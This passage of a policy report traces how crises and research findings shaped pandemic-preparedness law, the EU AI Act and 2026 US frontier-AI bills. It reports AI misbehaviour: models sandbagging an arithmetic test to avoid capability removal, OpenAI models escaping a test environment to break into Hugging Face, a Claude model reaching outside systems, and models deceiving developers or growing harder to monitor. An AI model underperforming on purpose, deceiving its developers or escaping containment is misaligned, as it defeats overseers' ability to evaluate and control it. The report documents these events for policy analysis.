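Congress's interest in COVID-19 didn't extend to preparing for the next pandemic. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years, and Congress never provided it. In March 2022, House leaders dropped $15.6 billion in COVID-19 money from a spending bill while it was still killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws limiting the powers of health officials, so a crisis can also lead to laws that make it harder to respond to the next one.

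Congress passed its main preparedness reform, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, in December 2022 as part of the year-end spending bill. The act created a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy and made the CDC director subject to Senate confirmation. It left out the independent commission on the COVID-19 response that an earlier version had included. The sponsors were Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican who had introduced the original preparedness act in 2006 and was about to retire. His retirement and the end of that Congress gave them a deadline, and they could attach the act to a spending bill that had to pass.

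The new office opened in 2023. In 2025 the second Trump administration left it largely unstaffed, although the statute remained in force.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

International negotiators took longer. WHO's member states agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, missed their first deadline in May 2024 and adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. By then Trump had ordered the United States to leave WHO.

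To reach agreement, negotiators left the hardest subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to a later annex. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would receive some of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from that material. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts the annex.

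Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'* reports that the annex was due at the May 2026 assembly, but all member states supported more time. Talks in September ended without consensus. Another round ended on 13 November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced that countries had reaffirmed their aim of finishing for the May 2027 assembly. That would be more than seven years after COVID-19 emerged.

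The dispute is about what countries get for sharing pathogen samples and data. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African countries want access and benefits to have equal legal weight. Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep control of the samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. Others doubt that such controls can work, because companies may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere. Manufacturers and several wealthy countries also worry that conditions could slow research in an emergency. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that countries will share faster if they can see what they receive in return.

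Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the final stage of the original talks, argued for moving quickly in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) because long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. She returned in November to help lead the talks on the annex. But Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for an advocacy network that supports developing countries, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush given the stakes. A quick annex with weak duties on companies would mainly suit the countries that already make vaccines.

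Declining attention therefore explains only part of the delay. Countries were already arguing over vaccine access in 2021, when attention was at its height, and more attention might have made them less willing to compromise. But a government clearly risks less now by letting another deadline pass. Voters could see the results of poor coordination every day in 2021, while few will notice if the annex is delayed again in 2027.

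### The lapse of the preparedness act

Congress has also never renewed the American preparedness act's funding authorisations on time. It wrote them to expire after about five years, but the first renewal was about 17 months late and the second almost nine. The American Hospital Association's *House passes legislation to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2019) records that the House passed a bill for the second renewal late in 2018, but the Senate didn't finish it before that Congress ended, so the House had to pass it again.

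Many provisions expired again at the end of September 2023, although both chambers had started work in time. In July a Senate committee approved a renewal 17 to 3, according to AHA's *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2023), while House Republicans advanced their own bills largely without Democratic support. The two sides disagreed mainly about what belonged in the bill. The Senate version included a section on drug shortages, which House Republicans considered a separate subject. The Food and Drug Administration had also tried to add its own proposals because it expected the bill to pass, as Citeline's *FDA* reported. People try to attach more measures to a bill when it looks more likely to pass, and each addition can bring new opponents.

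Congress then extended seven provisions until the end of 2024. That December, leaders put a full renewal into a year-end spending package, but dropped it along with most of the package's health measures after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill. On 24 November 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, the Republican who had asked about the blackmail test, introduced a new renewal. Its title keeps the act's initials but drops the word "pandemic". Trahan's office argues in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) that the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and for companies that make medical supplies. The bill had less than six weeks to pass before the Congress ended, so its best chance was to be included in a year-end bill.

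The lapse is only partial because authorisation and funding are separate. An authorising law creates a programme and usually specifies a sum that Congress may spend on it, while a spending law provides the money. Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires, as it did in 2024 for the main grants to health departments and hospitals. Some legal powers, such as the authority to reassign certain state and local staff in an emergency, do end on their expiry dates unless Congress extends them. In October 2026, HHS was still recruiting for two preparedness advisory committees, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026). But in February 2026 ASM, the professional society for microbiologists, complained that a council on antibiotic resistance had not met for about a year. The lapse may not be the reason, since an administration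 can also choose not to convene a council.

### The case for and against expiry dates

An expiry date gives people with new evidence a scheduled chance to influence Congress. Committees hold hearings, agencies have to defend their programmes, and outside groups know years in advance when to have proposals ready. The preparedness act gives some support to this argument. The 2013 renewal added measures for children, whom the H1N1 pandemic had hit hard, and the 2019 renewal added programmes on infectious diseases after Ebola and Zika. Without those deadlines, Congress might have approved the emergency money and left the permanent law unchanged. An expiry date can also make a new law easier to pass, because doubters know it will end unless Congress renews it.

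The objection is that the law can end without anyone deciding to end it. Supporters have to win a new majority, find floor time and keep unrelated disputes out of the bill, while opponents need only delay. This favors whoever benefits when the law lapses. The expiry date also has no connection to the evidence. Congress completed its 2019 review just before Crimson Contagion and about six months before COVID-19 appeared, leaving the lessons of both for a renewal that is now more than three years late.

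The effect of an expiry date depends heavily on what stops when it passes. When the chemical site security programme lapsed, inspections ended. The preparedness grants continued, so the public lost less protection, but Congress also had less reason to finish the renewal. A lapse that ends more of a programme puts more pressure on legislators to renew it, but also does more damage if they don't. Congress missed both deadlines, which weakens the claim that an expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law. The expiry date did lead to hearings and draft bills in 2023, but not to a vote.

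## Changing a law during negotiation: the EU AI Act

Legislators negotiated the European Union's AI Act for almost three years. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of that period, while they could still add rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to a proposal that hadn't mentioned them. The American preparedness act returns to Congress because parts of it expire. The AI Act has no expiry date, but legislators reopened it in 2026 because some of its duties were about to start.

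### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU laws. Each proposal goes to the Council of the EU and the European Parliament, which work on it separately. The Council represents the national governments. Officials from the 27 countries negotiate first, their ambassadors settle most of the remaining disputes, and ministers approve the result. In the Parliament, lead members called rapporteurs draft amendments, committees vote on them, and then the full Parliament votes.

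Negotiators from the Council and the Parliament then meet with the Commission in talks called trilogues, mostly in private. They compare the versions line by line and look for a compromise, so a subject that neither version covers is hard to add. The Council and the Parliament must both approve the final text. Approval in the Council usually requires 55 percent of the countries, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Four countries with more than 35 percent of the population can block a law.

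An EU regulation binds people and companies directly, but its duties often start in stages. It can also authorize the Commission to adopt delegated and implementing acts, the EU's closest equivalent to American rulemaking. A delegated act changes or adds to less essential parts of the law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. An implementing act sets the details of how the law applies, usually after a committee of national officials votes on it.

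### ChatGPT's arrival between the two positions

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. For example, it classified software that ranked job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. A model that could rank applicants, write code and answer medical questions didn't fit this scheme.

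Some governments noticed the gap early. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested leaving most general-purpose systems out of the Act. France took over the chair in January 2022 and proposed some duties for these systems. The Czech Republic, which followed in July, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out how in a later implementing act, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

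The Czech chair had sent out its final compromise by 15 November 2022, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). The ambassadors prepared it for ministers on 18 November (Council of the EU, *Summary Record*, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December, and the press release quoted the Czech minister on the "delicate balance" they had achieved (Council of the EU, *Council of EU*, 2022).

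ChatGPT came out six days before the Council's formal vote, but after governments had finished negotiating. The governments were unlikely to reopen a compromise among 27 countries over a product less than a week old. BusinessEurope, an employers' lobby, objected even to the Council's cautious text, arguing that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach.

The Parliament was still working on its position and had about six months to respond. Its committees voted on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament approved the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The table shows how the treatment of general-purpose models changed.

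| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Category** | None | General-purpose AI systems | Foundation models | General-purpose AI models, with an upper tier for "systemic risk" |
| **Main duties** | None specific to them | Some high-risk requirements, adapted later by the Commission | Reduce risks, check training data, document and register the model | Documentation and a copyright policy; the upper tier must also reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
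| **Testing** | None specific to them | Left to the implementing act | Evaluation with independent experts, for every foundation model | Evaluation, including adversarial testing, for the upper tier only |

ChatGPT let politicians try the technology themselves, which no technical report could do, though its release was neither a safety finding nor a disaster. Members of the Parliament also had arguments and draft amendments to draw on, because specialists had been warning about the gap in the proposed law since 2021.

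If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, the Council would have had time to write detailed rules too, and the trilogues would have started from two serious proposals. Those rules might have been narrower, because in 2022 researchers had published very few tests of dangerous capabilities. A release in November 2023 would probably have been worse for supporters of regulation, because the Parliament would already have voted and the trilogues would have been almost over. Negotiators might well have kept the Council's implementing act, leaving the rules to a Commission that by 2025 was trying to simplify the law. This is guesswork, but it suggests that the Parliament's slower pace made a large difference.

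### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. On 17 April twelve members of the Parliament, including both rapporteurs for the AI Act, replied with their own letter. They disagreed with some of the institute's more alarmist statements but shared its main concern, and promised rules for foundation models in the Act.

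The rapporteurs had already circulated draft duties for general-purpose AI in mid-March, before the pause letter appeared, so the letter can't have been their source. It may have made those duties easier to defend in committee, but the pause it requested never became part of the negotiations. In April, another group of researchers, including Timnit Gebru, published a brief arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. They were less famous than some of the pause letter's signatories, but the committees could vote on what they proposed.

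The best-known warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The committees had voted 19 days earlier, and the full Parliament kept most of their text on foundation models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement in her annual speech that September. The statement therefore reached the first degree of uptake at a very high level, but it proposed nothing that a drafter could use.

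At the end of June, more than 150 executives from firms such as Siemens and Renault also wrote a letter warning that the Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness.

### Resistance from France, Germany and Italy

By late October 2023 the negotiators had moved toward tiered rules, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. On 10 November representatives of France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for the models themselves, and a technical meeting broke up early. The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish basic information about their models and face no penalties at first.

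France and Germany each had an AI company to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both companies hoped to compete with the American laboratories, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral. France, Germany and Italy together had about 47 percent of the EU's population, so they needed only one more country to block the Act.

Both sides were under time pressure. Spain, which was chairing the talks, would hand over to Belgium on 1 January, and European elections were due in June 2024. A new Parliament would have brought new negotiators and perhaps a different majority, although the proposal would not have expired the way a US bill does at the end of a Congress. Then, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The episode revealed nothing about any model, but Brando Benifei, one of the rapporteurs,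 argued that it showed why Europe couldn't rely on voluntary agreements.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. The three governments failed to keep binding duties out of the Act, but the final rules were much lighter than the Parliament's. Only models with systemic risk must be evaluated, and the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Mistral's models were below that level at the time. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the paperwork, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

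The negotiators were discussing tiers before the joint paper, so the resistance was responsible for only part of this. Its main effects were probably to keep the upper tier small and to leave more of the detail to the code. France held out until February 2024, when the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. CSIS concludes that the EU regime still covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

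### From a GPT-4 test to the text of the Act

One passage of the Act has a fairly clear origin in evaluation research. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, which it did not manage to do. In July, the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies that included checking whether models could "make copies of themselves". A G7 code of conduct used almost the same words in October, and so does recital 110 of the Act, which lists examples of systemic risk.

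The evidence for this chain is the wording. The Act's drafters probably copied the phrase from the international documents without reading the test report, and people had worried about self-copying AI long before 2023. A recital creates no duty by itself, although it guides how officials interpret the binding article that requires developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The test's result was reassuring, but the test showed that testers could check for self-copying, so negotiators could plausibly ask developers to do it.

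### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain how to run a good evaluation. Lawmakers left this to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities and advocacy groups could comment on three drafts, so a researcher with a new result could send it directly to the people writing the text. Bengio led the group on reducing technical risks, and Rishi Bommasani, who also co-authored the California report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency.

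The drafters used this flexibility. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British testing group, told several models to do well on an arithmetic test, but also let them discover that developers would remove some of their abilities if they scored above 50 percent. Three of the models got more questions wrong than they otherwise did, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Other groups were studying the problem too. Under the final Code, published seven months later, developers should design evaluations that minimise the risk of sandbagging. A statute negotiated in 2023 could hardly have included such a provision.

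The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Code also calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, which CSIS notes the Act doesn't require. The Code was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties it explained began to apply.

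### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to follow and national authorities to supervise them, and both were late. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but missed that date because they disagreed about AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move. *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Garrigues, points out how late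 this was.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| **Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| **Enforcement against general-purpose models** | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

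The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), also moved machinery largely out of the Act and into the separate law on machinery safety. It extended some relief for small firms to medium-sized ones and softened a duty to train staff in using AI. It gave the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for more of the products built on them, but removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act.

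Safety findings played no visible part in the delay. The law's 47 introductory recitals attribute the delay to late standards, missing authorities and compliance costs, and none cites a test of a model. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April, during the negotiations, but the concern over Mythos was mainly about general-purpose models, and the dates for those models did not change. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, after both institutions had voted.

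Evidence of harm did affect one part of the amended Act, a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and others that could foreseeably produce such material if their providers fail to take reasonable precautions. The Commission's proposal hadn't included it. In January 2026, an international scandal broke out over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had produced sexualised images of women and children at users' request. The recitals don't name Grok, but they refer to the spread of "nudification" apps since the original Act. The new law came about six months after the scandal, which is very fast for the EU.

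The ban met most of the conditions Birkland's work suggests. The practice had real victims and a company to blame, and few businesses wanted to defend it in public. Just as important, legislators were already amending the Act and had a deadline to finish.

Critics disagree about whether the delay helped. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. Supporters of strict rules could also object to buying time, because people affected by high-risk systems will wait longer for protection. The official explanation is still plausible, because companies can't easily prove that they meet unfinished standards. But it also means that rules the Parliament and the Council had already agreed on were postponed because officials and standards bodies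 prepared too late.

### The AI Office's powers from August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, a year after the duties began. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office does most of this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

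A scientific panel gives outside experts a formal way to reach the Office. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, and they can send an alert if they suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. The testing group with the 12 bad trials could take its result to a panel member without waiting for a bill or a comment period. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it reaches officials who have the power to demand documents.

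The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about the year's loss-of-control incidents. The companies had to explain every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These requests are close to the fourth degree of uptake, although requesting information is a mild way to apply a law.

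The Act generally doesn't cover testing before a model's release, which may limit what the Office can enforce. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises *New York Times* reporting that this left enforcement unclear. The Council's 2022 text had already excluded AI used solely for research and development. That was a reasonable way to protect laboratories when few people expected a model under test to attack another company.

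Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She had some basis for this, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to manage systemic risks and keep the models secure, and a company with models on the EU market can't easily separate those duties from how it tests its next model. But Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was not at the level he wanted. In November, civil society groups and researchers including Russell asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about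 themselves.

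## The US Congress and the AI incidents of 2026

The European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 because the AI Act already gave it that power. No American agency had an equivalent law to use. Members of Congress discussed the same incidents for months and wrote several bills in response, but by early December they had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI safety.

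### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025, the main debate about AI policy in Congress was whether to stop states from regulating AI. The House put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but had failed by 5 December, according to posts by the newsletter Transformer reproduced on lightnews.app. The White House issued an executive order on a national AI framework that month and recommendations for legislation in March 2026. CSIS notes that states kept passing AI laws anyway.

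Attempts at preemption had failed, but many Republicans still wanted a single national standard, so supporters of safety rules could ask for federal duties in exchange for preemption. Delay also hurt opponents of regulation. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that these opponents had spent a year disrupting executive orders and stalling in Congress, and noted that Illinois had passed a bill in the meantime.

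### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. The finding came from testing and no one had been harmed, but the announcement changed federal policy within weeks. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed national security concerns about AI until then, and calls the change since April remarkable.

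On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes what followed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release, and in July the administration approved a wider launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

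The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events largely supports its claim that the scheme was voluntary in name only. A company that had just seen a rival lose its product would be reluctant to refuse a request. The Mythos finding therefore had an effect much like the fourth degree of uptake, in which officials apply a law, although Congress had not explicitly given anyone the power to approve AI models.

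Congress also acted, but more slowly. On 4 June two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined federal safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of some state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois may have influenced the timing as much as Mythos did. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said it was probably no coincidence that the draft appeared so soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill. IAPP also noted that both sponsors sat on the relevant subcommittee but neither had a leadership role on the full committee, so they couldn't schedule a markup themselves.

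The draft had critics on both sides. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Safety groups objected to the clause preempting state laws, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, according to ArcaMax. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that the preemption clause made it worse than no law.

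### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the main safety provisions of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

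The bill was almost certainly ready before the incident, which brought attention to a text that members had already negotiated. The file name of the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office includes the date 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure.

The July bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Large developers would have had to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years, would also have had to give a licensed private assessor continuous access. The Commerce Secretary could have restricted a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. Developers could have challenged the order in court. No federal official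 could have restricted a model on those grounds in any other way, which looks like a response to the June export controls. In return, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on the same subjects, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target.

The bill's definitions only partly fit the July incident. A loss of control would have counted as a critical safety incident, which developers must report. But an emergency order required a risk that a single incident would cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and a break-in at one company's servers would be hard to describe that way. The bill also made a model's deception of its developer reportable only if it happened outside a designed evaluation, so the 12 trials with the logging software probably would not have qualified.

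In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, asked for new language on containing models and a committee markup in September, because of what had happened at Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He was attempting the second degree of uptake, a change to a text. But no markup followed in time, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed the July referral to committee as the latest action.

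Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, responded to the incident more directly. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced it within days of the disclosure. It would require powerful models to have a shutdown mechanism that a human can activate, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A shutdown power is easy to explain after a model has escaped, and SB 1047 had included a similar shutdown requirement two years earlier.

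### The September warnings

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, alarmed Congress in early September. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". A day later Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then made more disclosures, and OpenAI's included incidents involving government websites in the United States and Australia, according to Lau and colleagues.

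On 9 September OpenAI published its post declaring the policy window open. Lehane asked for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, applied only to the few frontier laboratories, and wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns". The post mentioned "several serious" proposals in Congress but endorsed none by name. Three days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman matched the commitment the same day. Later in the month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

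Lawmakers quoted these events freely, so the findings clearly reached the first degree of uptake. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that incidents with rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and asked for a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as Solender reported. They had introduced the bill in autumn 2025. Its central requirement, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, was that developers submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department programme before release. The incidents gave the senators a better argument for the same text. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had no comparable bill yet. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for independent monitors inside AI companies. He credited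 the idea to recent suggestions and said Congress should make it compulsory.

A separate group of senators was negotiating in private, and news reports show how quickly its prospects changed:

- On 10 September it seemed possible that senators from both parties would introduce a bill as early as the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
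- By 15 September they were discussing a duty of care, which would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, added that the draft would also override state AI laws.
- On 16 September the chance of action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", in the words of Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
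- On 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

President Trump and the Republican leaders of both chambers did not share the sense of emergency. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but had not released it and wasn't sure it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote and cited the tight schedule and other priorities.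 Roll Call reported, citing several Republican senators, that they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their party's weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

After Republican senators blocked the two requests for fast-track passage, supporters needed floor time, which no leader was offering.

### The accord and the companies' own proposals

On 29 September, the day news broke that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, staff dedicated to oversight, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These commitments resemble duties legislators had been trying to write into law since SB 1047, but the accord has no penalties.

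The administration may have gone further. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary, reported that on 9 October the administration required AI companies to report incidents after an Anthropic model had reached government networks. The summary mentions no penalty, and it is weak evidence for such a large change.

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered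 private evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would test the models, and the law would override some state rules. Anthropic replied that the draft only set out policies it had openly supported since June.

Anthropic's draft bill shows how a company can welcome regulation in public and still try to limit it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it even harder to stop a dangerous release. But the July version of FRONTIER used nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage, and it also overrode state laws. Both bills borrowed from California's law, so part of what looks like lobbying in the draft comes from an existing compromise.

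### The election and the December bills

Democrats won both chambers in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, but mainly on jobs, electricity bills near data centres and children's use of chatbots. The incidents that dominated September in Washington were not among these main topics, so the new majority had only a loose mandate on frontier safety.

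Members began releasing much stronger proposals when the old Congress had less than two months left. On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The three released a full draft on 2 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act the next day, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. The table relies mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

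| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests models** | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| **Safety standards** | Set by the government and binding | Models need approval under a licensing system | No binding federal standards |
| **Power over release** | Commerce Secretary can block a model | No release without a licence | Government can block dangerous models |
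| **State laws** | Stronger state laws stay in force | Stronger state laws stay in force | Stronger state laws stay in force |
| **Sponsors** | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat; Obernolte not formally on the new version |

All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That clause quite closely matches what happened to Hugging Face, and it and Jacobs's remark are together good evidence that the incidents reached the second degree of uptake. Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most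 of the act would apply only after 18 months.

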